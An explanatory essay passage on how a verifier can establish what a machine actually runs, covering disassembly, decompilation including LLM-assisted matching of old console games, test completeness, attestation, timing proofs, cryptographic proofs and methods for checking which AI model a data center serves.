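On x86 processors, the kind in most desktop computers, instructions also vary in length, so starting at the wrong byte can change the meaning of everything after it. *On The Decidability Of Disassembling Binaries* (Engel, Verbeek and Ravindran, 2024) gives an example in which the data byte 00 (in hexadecimal) comes just before 48 29 D8, an instruction that subtracts one register from another. A tool that decodes every byte in order reads 00 48 29 as an instruction that adds to a memory location. A tool that follows the program's jumps skips the data byte and finds the subtraction, but it can't determine where to continue when it reaches a jump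 to an address held in a register.

A crude way around this is to decode an instruction at every address and keep them all. Engel and colleagues note that the result behaves exactly like the original, as long as the program never changes its own instructions. Whether disassembly is decidable therefore depends on what we want from it. Engel and colleagues used the proof assistant Isabelle to prove five theorems about its decidability, each for a different use.

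Decoding every address is enough for debugging. A proof that a program is safe needs a list of every address execution can reach, preferably with few extras. Decompilation to source code needs considerably more, because the recovered code must still work when a compiler puts it at new addresses. For this, somebody has to supply the possible targets of every computed jump, and the program must never read its own instructions as data or jump into the middle of one.

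A compiler could record some of this information, but only for the jumps the program is supposed to make. If an attacker corrupts return addresses in memory, the processor may jump somewhere else. Engel and colleagues note that a list of the expected jumps is still useful, because an analyst can check whether the program ever makes a jump that isn't on it.

The summing chip avoids all these difficulties. Its instructions are one byte long, its program is in memory that it can't change, and every jump contains a fixed address. Starting at address 0 and following both outcomes of the test leads to all seven bytes.

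### Working out an unknown instruction set

If nobody has documented the processor, the verifier first needs to find out what its instructions do. An analyst with the netlist can work this out from the circuit. *CPU Adventure* (Xiao, 2019) describes how a team in a hacking competition did it with much less information. The organizers had invented a processor and written an adventure game for it. They gave contestants the game's machine code as a file of ones and zeros, and a server on which to play it. They also told them that the processor had four registers, 1 KiB of data memory and 32 KiB of instruction memory.

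Xiao opened the file in a text window and changed the window's width until the bits lined up in columns, which happened at 20 characters. The size of the processor's basic unit of storage therefore probably divided 20. A sequence of 425 bits occurred twice, 885 bits apart. The only numbers that divide both 20 and 885 are 1 and 5, so the machine apparently used five-bit units where most machines use bytes. That suggested Baudot, an old telegraph code with five bits per character. When Xiao decoded the file this way, the first 20,000 bits or so came out as gibberish and the rest as readable English. The gibberish was presumably the program, about 4,000 units long.

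He then split the program wherever he saw repetition. A sequence he wrote as p5f3 was very common, and three short instructions starting with f0, f1 and f2 always came before it. Together, the numbers in those three instructions formed addresses that pointed exactly to the beginnings of English sentences. So p5f3 had to be a call to a routine that prints text, and the other three had to load the text's address into registers.

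From then on, the text gave clues to what the code around it did. The instructions before "go south", "go north", "go east" and "go west" were the same except for a number, which was 1, 2, 4 or 8. Each number has a different bit set to 1, so the instructions were probably checking four bits that recorded which directions were open.

Xiao and a teammate, Zachary Wade, had a nearly complete listing in less than ten hours. They never decoded the instructions in the routine that produced random numbers, because the game used those instructions nowhere else. But the routine kept its state in only 15 bits, so its results had to repeat after at most 32,768 steps. Two other teammates entered the same command 100,000 times and found that the pattern of hits and misses repeated every 32,767 steps. They used the recorded pattern to predict the fights and won the game.

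Winning is good evidence that the parts of the listing the plan relied on were read correctly, since a misreading would probably have made the plan fail, but it is hardly evidence for the instructions that played no role. Xiao's team also knew the random-number routine only by its results, so they had not recovered a complete program.

This method wouldn't work on the seven bytes, which contain no text and use each instruction only once. A verifier who can load bytes into the summing machine and set its registers could instead try every possible instruction byte with every combination of values for A and B. With 256 bytes and 65,536 combinations, this takes about 16.8 million single steps. The results would show the complete effect of every instruction, assuming that the processor has no hidden state and that an instruction's address doesn't affect what it does.

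### Identifying the compiler

Executables don't usually record how they were built. *Recovering the Toolchain Provenance of Binary Code*, by Rosenblum, Miller and Zhu, starts from the idea that the code itself should show traces of the process that produced it. In *Extracting Compiler Provenance from Program Binaries*, the same researchers trained models to recognize machine code sequences typical of particular compilers. Newer classifiers usually identify the compiler's family correctly, at least for programs similar to their training data, but they identify the exact version less often.

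A single label can also be wrong for much of a program. Du, Court and colleagues point out in *Automatic Recovery of Fine-grained Compiler Artifacts at the Binary Level* that real executables combine functions compiled at different optimization levels, so they try to recover the individual optimizations instead. Code from an unfamiliar compiler is even harder to identify, because a classifier trained only on GCC and Clang has to assign it to one of them.

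These mistakes waste a verifier's time but don't lead to false conclusions, because the verifier next writes some source code, compiles it with the supposed toolchain and compares the result with the original. If the classifier was wrong, the comparison will usually fail. If it succeeds anyway, the verifier has found a compiler that reproduces the original.

### From instructions back to source text

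A decompiler first divides the machine code into blocks that run straight through and records which block can follow which. In the summing program, addresses 2 to 4 form a block that ends with a jump back to the test at address 1. The test can lead either into that block or out to address 5. This is the pattern of a while loop. Zapart describes a decompiler that replaces each such pattern with a single block, then looks for patterns among the new blocks, repeating until it finds no more.

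The decompiler then combines instructions into expressions, where small mistakes can change the meaning. Zapart illustrates this with code that adds 1 to a, sets b to twice a, and sets n to b − a. If a starts at 1, n ends up as 2. The combined expression he prints is (a+1)*2-a+1, which gives 4 because it lacks brackets around the second a+1.

Optimizing compilers make this step harder by replacing one operation with different ones. Van Emmerik and Waddington found code that divided a number x by 6 without a division instruction. It multiplied x by 715,827,883 and kept the upper 32 bits of the 64-bit product. The constant is (2³² + 2)/6, so the upper half of the product is x/6 plus a small excess, rounded down. For x from 0 to 2³¹ − 1, the excess is less than 1/6, too small to change the rounded result. Further instructions correct the result for negative numbers.

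The same compiler had replaced calls to the exponential function with a sequence of 11 instructions. Van Emmerik and Waddington had to recognize such sequences and translate them by hand. Someone who knows the compiler will spot a division by 6 much faster, but the calculation above proves that the instructions divide by 6 whichever compiler produced them.

Library code gives other clues. In one component of the speech-analysis program, 80 percent of the code came from standard libraries. A commercial tool recognized these functions by their patterns, so nobody had to decompile them. Since manufacturers publish the types of values their library functions accept, each call to these functions also revealed the types of some of the program's own variables.

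The prototype's source code was useful for names, but not for the layout of data structures, because a field might have moved between versions. Van Emmerik and Waddington took the layouts from the executable and left unknown fields with generic names, on the principle that "Incorrect information is worse than no information at all."

### Matching the original bytes

The strictest comparison is matching decompilation, which is popular among fans of old console games. They write C code until it compiles to exactly the machine code of the original game. GambiConf's *Can LLMs Really Do Matching Decompilation?* mentions complete matches for Super Mario 64 and The Legend of Zelda: Ocarina of Time.

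*The Unexpected Effectiveness of One-Shot Decompilation with Claude* (Willison, 2025) quotes Chris Lewis's description of decompiling Snowboard Kids 2, a Nintendo 64 game from 1999. The C code must be compiled with the same toolchain and settings as the original, and the result must use the same registers and instruction order.

With the exact compiler, one can compile the proposed source and compare its bytes with the original's instead of proving the two programs equivalent. The differences also show where the source is wrong. *Echo* (Bi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a proposed function loaded a character as a signed number, while the original loaded it as an unsigned one. Converting the character to an unsigned type where the function uses it fixed this. Tests with ordinary English text would have missed the error, because the two instructions give the same result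 for character codes below 128.

In another of their examples, the proposed source tested whether a number was divisible by 3 or 5, while the original tested for 11 or 13. The machine code contains neither 11 nor 13. To test for divisibility by 11, it multiplies the number by 3,123,612,579 and compares the low 32 bits of the product with a limit. Multiplying that constant by 11 gives one more than a multiple of 2³², so someone who notices the mismatch can work backwards to the 11.

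The test also rejects many correct programs. A small change in the source can make the compiler put a value in a different register without changing what the function does. A mismatch therefore doesn't show that the source is wrong, and most of the work in matching goes into differences that don't affect behavior.

#### Coding agents and old games

In *Using Coding Agents to Decompile Nintendo 64 Games*, Lewis used agents as research assistants. He chose the functions and tried to decompile them himself first, and he thought that relying on an agent alone would not get anyone far. He soon switched to running Anthropic's Claude in an unattended loop, sometimes for more than eight hours, as he describes in his post on one-shot decompilation. Claude received one function at a time, tried to match it and moved on. Lewis made more progress in three weeks this way than in the previous three months.

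Lewis writes in *The Long Tail of LLM-Assisted Decompilation* that the matched share of the code grew quickly from about 25 percent to 58 percent, then much more slowly to about 75 percent, where it stalled. He suspected that he might not get any further. But in *Snowboard Kids 2 is 100% Decompiled*, he announced that every function has a matching version in C. Some of these versions still contain inline assembly, which is machine instructions written directly into the C code. Matching those parts is less of an achievement, since anyone could match a whole game by pasting in its machine code.

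GambiConf's *Starting a Decompilation Project from Zero* reports matching 51 percent of Klonoa: Empire of Dreams, a 2001 game for the Game Boy Advance, with the help of Claude Code. An earlier automated pipeline had matched 74 percent of the functions in a benchmark, but Klonoa's functions are unusually large.

Lewis also wants the C code to look like something a programmer of the time might have written. This makes sense for people interested in the game's history, but the compiler can't check it, because two versions that match equally well may differ in every name and comment, and in anything else that compilation discards.

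#### What a match proves

If the compiler translated the recovered source correctly, a match shows that the source allows everything the machine code does, even if a different compiler originally produced that code. For example, Bi and colleagues' system, Echo, proposes source code together with one of 29 compiler versions and one of 29 combinations of settings, which gives 841 possible pairs.

Echo's developers tested it on Mirai, malware that attacks internet-connected devices. They used Mirai's default build settings, which are not among the 841. Echo still found exact matches for 22 of the 62 functions by combining other settings with suitable source code. Those combinations are as good evidence of what the functions do as a match with the original settings, although they don't show how the functions were actually built.

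Bi and colleagues describe these matches as explicit correctness guarantees, which is a little too strong. The comparison ignores addresses, which is reasonable, and treats each function separately, so a match gives no information about the functions that the matched function calls. The compiler could also have a bug that affects this source. Very short functions match easily. The shortest function in Mirai has two instructions, and its source could be almost anything that compiles to them.

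Undefined behavior causes another problem. In C, a function that adds two signed integers and one that adds two unsigned integers can compile to the same ADD instruction, so both sources match, but C requires overflow to wrap around only for the unsigned one. Recompiling the signed version later with a different compiler could produce a program that behaves differently from the original. Some compilers have a setting that makes signed integers wrap, and using it for both the match and the later build avoids this problem.

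### What neural decompilers achieve

Wolfram thought in *Decompilers* that recovering source code was normally reliable only if the machine code was a fairly direct translation, without much rearrangement or optimization. Language models have made this look too pessimistic for short functions, but it is hard to say by how much because researchers measure success in different ways.

In *Decaf*, Shypula, Bastani and Schwartz (2026) start with the output of Ghidra, a free traditional decompiler, and have a language model propose many versions of the source code. They compile each version, and a second model estimates which result is most likely equivalent to the original. The chance that at least one proposal passed the tests was 88 percent with 32 proposals, compared with 60 percent with one. Picking the right proposal is the difficult part, because someone decompiling an unknown program usually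 has no tests.

LLM4Decompile is an older system that also rewrites Ghidra's output. *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less* tests it and seven other systems differently. For each function, a program generates a large set of inputs by exploring what the original does, then runs the recovered version on the same inputs and compares its outputs, crashes and changes to memory with the original's.

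| System | Functions | What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decaf | Real functions from the ExeBench collection, compiled by GCC at optimization level O2, names removed | Passes the collection's tests | 83.9% |
| Decaf | The same | Compiles to the same bytes | 70.9% |
| LLM4Decompile | 291 functions from libraries on GitHub | Compiles | 90% |
| LLM4Decompile | The same | Agrees with the original on all generated inputs | 62% |
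| Echo | 62 functions from Mirai, with its default build settings | Compiles to the same instructions, apart from addresses | 35.5% |

Shypula and colleagues report that the best earlier neural system passed the tests for only 26.0 percent of the same ExeBench functions, so Decaf is a large improvement. But for 13 percent of the functions, Decaf's answer passed the tests but compiled to different bytes. Some of these answers are probably still equivalent to the original. Others may be wrong in ways that the tests missed, and we can't determine how many from the two percentages.

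#### Passing tests while being wrong

Of 12,133 recovered functions that passed all the tests supplied with three standard collections, 4.9 percent behaved differently from the original on at least one generated input. This figure is a lower bound, because the generated inputs don't cover every case.

An error rate of 4.9 percent per function is serious for a whole program. If a program has 50 functions and the errors are independent, the chance that all 50 are right is only about 8 percent.

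One of the wrong answers concerned a function called decode6, which converts a number into a position on a grid. The grid is divided into bands six columns wide, though the last band may be narrower. One system, SK2Decompile, merged the variables for the usual width and the current band's width. Its version passed all ten tests because none of them covered the last band. For a grid 16 wide and 8 high, it converted the number 100 to the position (8, −2), where the original gives (12, 6). Ghidra's output for the same function was much less readable but agreed with the original on all 100 generated inputs.

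#### Compiling more and matching less

The same thing happens on a larger scale with the GitHub functions. Ghidra's output compiled for 75 percent of them and agreed with the original for 74 percent. After LLM4Decompile rewrote that output, 90 percent compiled but only 62 percent agreed. Choosing between the systems by how much of their output compiles would therefore favor the one that is wrong more often.

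A traditional decompiler marks what it doesn't know with placeholders, which often prevent the code from compiling. A language model tends to replace them with definite types, names and constants, some of them invented. Among recovered GitHub functions that compiled, 53 percent of those with a newly introduced field, type or function name disagreed with the original, compared with 20 percent of the others. Harder functions may lead to both more invented names and more errors, so the invented names may not explain the whole difference.

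This matters most to people looking for security flaws. In another test, on 287 functions with known vulnerabilities, LLM4Decompile's versions of 25 functions no longer crashed on the inputs that crashed the originals. An analyst who read only the recovered source could miss the flaw in the original.

#### Agents as decompilers

General-purpose coding agents have had mixed results at decompilation. *Binary Decompilation LLM with Feedback-Driven Multi-Turn Refinement* (2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-5.6 alone with Codex, an agent that uses the same model. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, Codex raised the share of recovered programs that passed the benchmark's tests from 60.06 to 66.34 percent. On MBPP, a similar set, it lowered the share from 55.78 to 51.86 percent.

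Bi and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 matched 8.1 percent of the functions from Mirai with one attempt at each and 12.9 percent with up to 20 attempts. Codex matched only 4.8 percent, even though it could run the compilers and measure the remaining differences. Bi and colleagues suggest that Codex put too little effort into each function because it handled many in one session. This would fit Lewis's experience, since his loop gave Claude a single function per session.

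#### Adding a proof

None of these success rates measures how often equivalence was proved. But a verifier can treat a language model like any other unreliable optimizer or translator, and use an equivalence checker to compare the recovered function with the machine code. If the check fails, the point of failure may show what to repair. For SK2Decompile's version of decode6, a proof attempt would have failed at the narrow last band.

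## Evidence from outside the machine: tests, attestation and proofs of output

An equivalence checker needs the machine code, which a verifier may be unable to get. The machine's owner may not let anyone open it, or it may be in a distant data center. The verifier then has to rely on the machine's answers and their timing, and perhaps on a signed report or a mathematical proof that the machine produces.

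### Testing every input

The summing chip accepts only 256 inputs, so a tester can quickly try them all. Correct outputs for every input show that the chip implements its program, but only if nothing carries over from one run to the next.

Suppose the first stored byte is 10000001 instead of 00000000. The chip then jumps to address 1 without clearing register B. If B holds 0 when the power comes on, the first run gives the right sum, but the next run adds its numbers to the old sum. For example, input 3 gives 6 the first time and 12 the second. A tester who switches the chip off and on before every input sees 256 right answers, while one who leaves it on finds the error almost at once.

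Leaving the power on doesn't reveal every hidden state. With three extra flip-flops, a chip could keep track of how much of a secret sequence of eight inputs has arrived and give a wrong answer to the eighth. It would pass any test that doesn't contain the sequence. There are 256⁸, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, sequences of eight inputs, and trying them all at a thousand per second would take about 585 million years.

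Edward Moore proved in 1956 that whatever finite set of tests a machine has passed, some other machine would have given the same answers but would behave differently under further tests. *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (Vaandrager and Melse, 2024) gives a short argument for this. If the longest test has N inputs, a faulty machine can follow the specification for N inputs and depart from it afterwards.

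### Tests that are complete up to a limit

A machine that departs from its specification only after N inputs needs enough internal states to count that far. So if the tester can assume a limit on the number of states, a finite set of tests may be conclusive. Vasilevskii and Chow independently found a way to construct such a set, and *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues, 2026) illustrates their method with a small machine.

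The machine reads a's and b's one at a time, and its output is 1 whenever the letter before the last was an a. It has four states, one for each possible pair of most recent letters, with missing letters counting as b's. The tester first finds words that lead to each state, here the empty word, a, aa and ab. The tester also needs words that distinguish the states. The empty word, which means checking the current output, separates the states with output 1 from those with output 0. Entering an a and checking the output again separates the two states within each group.

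Each test is a word that reaches a state, followed by arbitrary letters, then a word that distinguishes between states. If the machine under test may have up to k more states than the specification, the tests must together try every word of up to k + 1 letters in the middle. A machine within this limit that passes all the tests behaves as specified on every input, however long.

With no extra states, the middle part can be empty, a or b, so there are 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 combinations, some of which produce the same test. With 20 extra states, the middle part has 4,194,303 possibilities, about 1.4 million times as many. According to *Complementing Model Learning with Mutation-Based Fuzzing* (2016), the total length of the tests grows in the worst case like p^(k+1) × n³, where p is the number of input symbols, n is the number of states in the specification and k is the number of extra states.

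The summing chip needs only one state between runs, because each answer should depend only on the current input. If we treat a whole run as one step, p is 256. Trying each input once is conclusive if the chip has no extra states. With one extra state, the tester has to try all 65,536 pairs of inputs, starting each pair from the same initial state. With seven extra states, the tester has to try every sequence of eight inputs, which is why the chip with the secret sequence is so hard to detect.

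Vaandrager and Melse think that a small limit on the number of states is unrealistic, since a single extra yes-or-no variable can double that number. They propose assuming instead that every state of the machine can be reached by one of the tester's access words followed by at most k arbitrary inputs. They prove that the Vasilevskii–Chow tests, among others, are also conclusive under this assumption. Three other well-known methods don't always produce conclusive tests under it. For the summing chip with k = 1, testing all pairs of inputs then covers machines with up to 257 states instead of two.

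This assumption seems reasonable for accidental faults, such as the failure to clear B, which shows up after a single run, but it is a poor one for an adversary, who can make the secret sequence longer.

### How long a machine must run without failing

Most programs have too many possible inputs to test them all. A tester can run the machine on inputs like those it will receive in use and estimate how often it fails. This works well when the reliability requirement is modest. If failures occur at a constant rate λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in t hours is e^(−λt). To be 99 percent confident that the machine fails less than once in 10,000 hours on average, the tester needs about 46,000 hours without a failure, which 100 copies running in parallel can provide in about 19 days.

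Aircraft controls and similar systems have much stricter requirements. By the same calculation, 99 percent confidence in less than one failure per billion hours requires 4.6 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 525,000 years. Testing ten thousand copies at once would still take more than 52 years.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission must be no more than one in a billion. They calculate that a single copy that just meets this requirement would run for 1.14 million years on average before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the tester would wait 114 years. One failure is weak evidence about a rate, so Butler and Finelli say the tester needs at least two to keep the risk of accepting a bad system reasonably low.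 In one of their examples, with stricter limits on the risk of error, the tester needs three failures, which takes 342 years.

Testing time depends on the number of inputs that must be tested, so a system that rarely has to act is easier to test. If it receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing can replace the 1.14 million years. Butler and Finelli don't think this helps much, because a flight control system typically handles ten or more inputs per second.

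They also reject extrapolating from the rate at which bugs disappear. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 98 percent after the first correction to 0.08 percent after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required reliability after 23 corrections, but finding the last of these bugs would take about 340,000 years of testing.

Ashmore (2014) is less pessimistic, arguing in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. This is compatible with Butler and Finelli's result, which concerns extremely low failure rates. A proof about the design has a large advantage at such rates because its length doesn't depend on how rarely a failure would occur.

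### Attestation

Attestation is meant to give a verifier a trustworthy report of which program a machine has loaded, so the verifier need not infer the program from its outputs. Hardware records each program before it runs. A report from the program itself would be worthless, because an altered program could give the original's name.

When the power comes on, the processor first runs a small program in permanent memory. This program reads the next program to run and calculates its hash h, a short fingerprint that would almost certainly change if any bit of that program changed. It sends h to the hardware, which replaces the value in a register R with the hash of R and h together. Software can change R only in this way, so it can't set R to a value of its choice. The second program does the same for the third before starting it, and so on.

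An altered program can't remove its own fingerprint, because the previous program recorded that fingerprint before starting it. It can record false fingerprints for the programs that come after it, but R will already have the wrong value.

The verifier then sends a fresh random number. The chip signs this number together with R, using a secret key that the manufacturer put inside, and the verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate. The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old report. Finally, the verifier calculates what R should be if the machine loaded the expected programs and compares this with the reported R.

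If everything matches, a chip that holds this key loaded these bytes when it started. A reproducible build can connect the bytes to source code, and a proof can connect the source code to a specification. The report does not show whether the bytes are correct. If the summing program's integers have no upper limit, a genuine report would confirm that the chip holds seven bytes that give the wrong answer for input 23.

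A flaw in a loaded program may also let an attacker change the memory later without changing R. The signature identifies a key, which may not be in the machine the verifier means to check. A machine running the wrong program could forward the random number to a machine elsewhere that runs the right one, and pass on that machine's report.

Attestation depends on the key staying secret and the hardware recording the right fingerprints. Researchers showed in 2025 and 2026 that people with physical access to a server can defeat these protections in some commercial processors. Attestation is therefore least reliable when the verifier doesn't trust the machine's owner.

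### Inferring the memory from timed replies

In the unrefereed note *Alien vs. Quine, The Vanishing Circuit*, Gratzer and Naccache describe a method that needs no secret key. Their example is a buyer of empty SIM cards who suspects that the seller has hidden a program on them. The program might imitate the real operating system until it receives a certain signal, then reveal the buyer's keys to the seller. The buyer assumes only that the card's hardware specification is correct.

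The approach was tested on a slightly modified Motorola 68HC05, a simple eight-bit processor with 256 bytes of memory, two of which are for input and output. In the first version, the buyer loads a 19-byte program that prints the whole memory, including itself, and fills the remaining 235 bytes with random data. A hidden program would then have to reproduce all of the random data while taking up some of the same memory itself.

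Gratzer and Naccache conjecture that only their program can pass this test, but they can't prove it. They show why with a similar program containing an instruction that adds 1 to the byte holding its own code. The byte changes from 3C to 3D, the code for a harmless instruction, before the program prints it. A program that contained 3D from the start would print the same output.

The second version also uses time, and for this one they give a proof. The buyer counts clock cycles and can cut the power at any moment. The program begins with four instructions:

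| Instruction | Clock cycles |
|---|---|
| Copy the input to register X | 3 |
| Copy X to the output | 4 |
| Load the byte at address X into register A | 3 |
| Copy A to the output | 4 |

The buyer first checks that each new input appears at the output after seven cycles, and cuts the power before the eighth. On this processor the output is a memory cell, and any instruction that changes a memory cell takes at least four cycles, so two changes would take at least eight. The program therefore had time to change only the output, and can't have rewritten itself.

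The buyer then lets the program run for 14 cycles. Input 2 produces 2 and then BE, the code that should be at address 2. Input 6 produces 6 and then F6, the code that should be at address 6. Gratzer and Naccache show that none of the processor's other instructions could have produced these outputs in the time available. Three more experiments identify the rest of a loop that prints the first 256 bytes of memory, which the buyer can now trust.

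This method requires trust in a table of instructions and their timing, rather than in a manufacturer's key as attestation does. If the seller has put a faster processor in the card, a hidden program may have time to calculate the expected replies, and the proof no longer applies. The buyer must also have the device in hand and control its power. Extending the method to a modern processor would be difficult, because the time an instruction takes often depends on what the processor did before. Gratzer and Naccache were still trying to extend it to more complex processors when they wrote the note.

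### Running the computation again

A verifier who cares only about particular answers doesn't need to know what is in the machine's memory. The simplest check is to run the same program on the same input on a trusted machine and compare the outputs. For the summing program, the verifier could instead calculate the answer with the formula n(n + 1)/2, taking care to account for integer wraparound.

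Repeating every run doubles the computation, so the verifier may prefer to repeat a random sample. If the verifier repeats 1 percent of the runs and 300 runs have wrong answers, the chance of missing all 300 is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. Sampling works well against somebody who cheats often to save money. However, a single wrong answer has a 99 percent chance of going undetected, which matters if the attacker only wants to change that answer.

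Two machines can agree and both be wrong. Rerunning a computation on another core would expose an error from a defective core, but not a bug in the program that both cores run. Using separately written programs helps less than one might hope. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program, written separately from the same specification, on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their errors had been independent.

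Suppose three versions of a program vote on each answer, and each version fails once in a million runs. If the failures are independent, two or more versions fail together about three times in a trillion runs. If the versions always fail on the same inputs, the vote is wrong once in a million runs, as often as a single version.

### Cryptographic proofs of computation

A cryptographic proof lets a verifier check an answer without rerunning the program. The prover, the person or company that ran the program, supplies the answer along with a proof that following the program's rules leads to it.

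For input 3, n has the values 3, 2, 1, 0 at successive tests of the loop, and s has the values 0, 3, 5, 6. Let t be the number of completed passes. The formulas n(t) = 3 − t and s(t) = t(7 − t)/2 give all these values. Each pass has to add n to s, so the formulas must satisfy

s(t + 1) − s(t) − n(t) = 0.

They do so for every t, including values such as 1,000 that don't correspond to any pass.

Suppose a dishonest prover claims that the sum is 7. The simplest formula that gives 0, 3, 5, 7 makes the left side of the equation equal to t(t − 1)/2. This is 0 for the first two passes, which are right, and 1 for the third, which is wrong. It is also different from 0 at every other value of t. At t = 1,000, for example, it is 499,500. If the verifier picks t at random from a trillion values, the chance of missing the lie is two in a trillion.

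This works because a polynomial of low degree can't be 0 at many points unless it is 0 everywhere. One false step therefore makes the equation fail at almost every point, so the verifier only has to check one. The prover must commit to the formulas before learning t, because otherwise it could choose formulas that pass at that point. Practical systems do the arithmetic modulo a large prime number and need additional equations for operations such as wrapping at 256. Many also use zero-knowledge proofs, which hide part of the computation, such as the numbers inside a company's AI model.

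The verifier has to trust the cryptography, the checking program and the translation of the program into equations, but not the prover's hardware. If a defective core makes an error that changes the answer, the proof should fail, just as it would if the prover lied.

Producing the proof takes far more work than running the program. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security for AI models offered over the internet, reports that the zkLLM system needs just under 15 minutes per proof for language models with up to 13 billion parameters (the numbers set by training). Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues point out in *DiFR* (2025) that this work must be repeated for every pass through the model, and each pass produces only one token, which is a word or part of a word. They quote 803 seconds for proving and 986 seconds for a preparatory commitment, so an answer of 2,000 tokens would take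 about 19 days of proving and 23 days of preparation. Another system takes 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters, or about 61 days for the same answer.

A provider that always uses the same model might be able to reuse much of the preparation, so 23 days may be an overestimate. But proving alone takes far too long for ordinary use.

Even a proof that took little compute to produce would leave most of the original question unanswered. A valid proof that the summing program gives 6 for input 3 doesn't show that the chip on the table calculated it, because the owner could have sent the input to another computer that produced both the answer and the proof. It also doesn't show that the chip would give the right answer for any other input, or that the machine didn't send a copy of the input to somebody else. These gaps may not matter to a customer who only wants the sum,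 but they matter a lot when the claim is about what the machine does.

### Which AI model is the data center running?

Customers of AI companies have a practical version of this problem. They send text to a data center and pay for answers from a particular model, but can't see what produced the answers. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) explains that a provider might cheat to save money by substituting a smaller model, an older version or a heavily quantized one, which stores its parameters with fewer bits.

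Honest providers also make mistakes. Karvonen and colleagues mention tests of companies that offered the model Kimi K2. Some of the companies' copies matched a reference version only 61 to 72 percent of the time on a rough measure of how the model used external tools. A bug at Anthropic kept the most likely tokens from being chosen and went unnoticed for weeks, although some answers to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters.

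#### Why honest runs differ

A verifier with a copy of the model could repeat the computation and compare the answers. Any difference would prove an error for the summing chip, but two runs of a large language model often give different answers even when both are carried out correctly.

The same model can give different answers to the same input because computers round numbers. If a computer that keeps only three significant digits adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004 and stores 1,000, and adding another 4 still leaves 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and stores 1,010. AI chips keep more digits but add up very long lists of numbers, and the order can depend on the type of chip and on how many other customers' requests the server is handling. The resulting small differences sometimes change which token scores highest, and the rest of the answer then continues from a different word.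 Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model that always chose the highest-scoring token received the same input 1,000 times and produced 80 different answers.

Software that always adds numbers in the same order can remove much of this variation on a fixed type of hardware, so a verifier can then compare outputs exactly. But many providers use several types of chip and their own software, so the verifier usually has to decide how much variation to accept.

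#### Comparing tokens

Token-DiFR, one of two methods that Karvonen and colleagues developed, makes the comparison stricter by controlling the randomness. A language model gives every possible next token a score, and the software usually adds random noise to the scores before picking the highest. If the provider and the verifier generate the noise from the same starting number, they should nearly always pick the same token.

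Suppose the verifier's scores, with noise, are 4.8 for "dog", 4.7 for "cat" and 1.3 for "fish". The verifier subtracts the score of the word in the provider's answer from the highest score. The difference is 0 for "dog", 0.1 for "cat", which rounding might explain, and 3.5 for "fish", which is suspicious. The verifier averages such differences over many tokens. This takes less computing time than generating the answer, because the verifier already has the text and can process all its tokens at once.

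More than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly in honest runs. Karvonen and colleagues measured how well the average difference separates honest from altered systems when the verifier wrongly flags at most 1 percent of honest batches. On this scale, where 1 is perfect, the method scored above 0.999 within 300 tokens for a model with only four bits per parameter. Subtler changes, such as storing the model's intermediate results for earlier tokens less precisely, took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

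The method had trouble with one larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, when honest runs came from two types of chip. The extra variation hid a slight increase in random noise and a bug that occasionally chose at random between the two most likely tokens. Using the same hardware as the provider solved this, and so did averaging differently.

One widely used software package differed from the reference as much as a system with less precise intermediate results did. Karvonen and colleagues leave it to the user to decide whether to accept such a difference. The specification therefore has to state which numerical differences are acceptable, just as the claim about the summing chip had to state which voltages count as 1. The verifier should set the threshold before seeing the results.

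#### Fingerprints from inside the model

The second method, Activation-DiFR, compares numbers from inside the model. The provider compresses these into a short fingerprint for each token and sends the fingerprints with the answer. The verifier runs the text through its own copy of the model and compares fingerprints. Two tokens are enough to detect four-bit parameters with a score above 0.999, because small deviations change the fingerprints even when the chosen tokens are the same.

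However, the fingerprints only show that the correct model processed the text, not that it wrote it. A dishonest provider could write any answer it liked, run it through the correct model afterwards and send valid fingerprints. The provider wouldn't save money this way, because it would take as much computing as the customer paid for, but it could manipulate the answers.

TOPLOC, an older fingerprint method, has the same weakness. Karvonen and colleagues found that its single fixed threshold doesn't detect quantization reliably, although *From Models to Services* says it detects changes to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision.

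#### Without the provider's help

The fingerprint methods require the provider to send extra data, and Token-DiFR normally requires a shared seed for the random noise. A customer acting alone can request answers generated without random noise and compare those. Karvonen and colleagues tried this on several companies offering a small open model.

In 2025, Gao and colleagues proposed model equality testing, which sends a model the same questions many times and compares the distribution of its answers with that of a trusted copy. According to *From Models to Services*, the test's median detection rate over a range of alterations was 77.4 percent with an average of ten answers per question. *One Token Is Enough* describes a cheaper test, which repeats an everyday question and measures only how often each one-token answer occurs. A dishonest provider cannot easily prepare a special response to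 the question because it looks ordinary.

| Method | What the verifier needs | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | A trusted copy and many answers | Median detection rate of 77.4% |
| Token-DiFR | A trusted copy and the same random noise | Score above 0.999 for four-bit parameters, within 300 tokens |
| Activation-DiFR | A trusted copy and fingerprints from the provider | Score above 0.999 for four-bit parameters, with 2 tokens |
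| zkLLM | A proof from the provider | Just under 15 minutes per proof |

The percentages and scores in the table measure different things, so they don't show how much better one method is than another. They also come from tests with known alterations, and a provider who knows the method may be able to adapt. For example, Karvonen and colleagues show that a simpler test, which measures how likely the answers are under the correct model, becomes nearly useless if the provider adjusts the amount of random noise in a quantized model, though Token-DiFR still detected the quantization.

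Methods that use a trusted copy need the model's parameters, which many companies keep secret. Without them, a customer can only compare new answers with earlier ones to detect a change. This wouldn't reveal a provider who had used the wrong model from the start.

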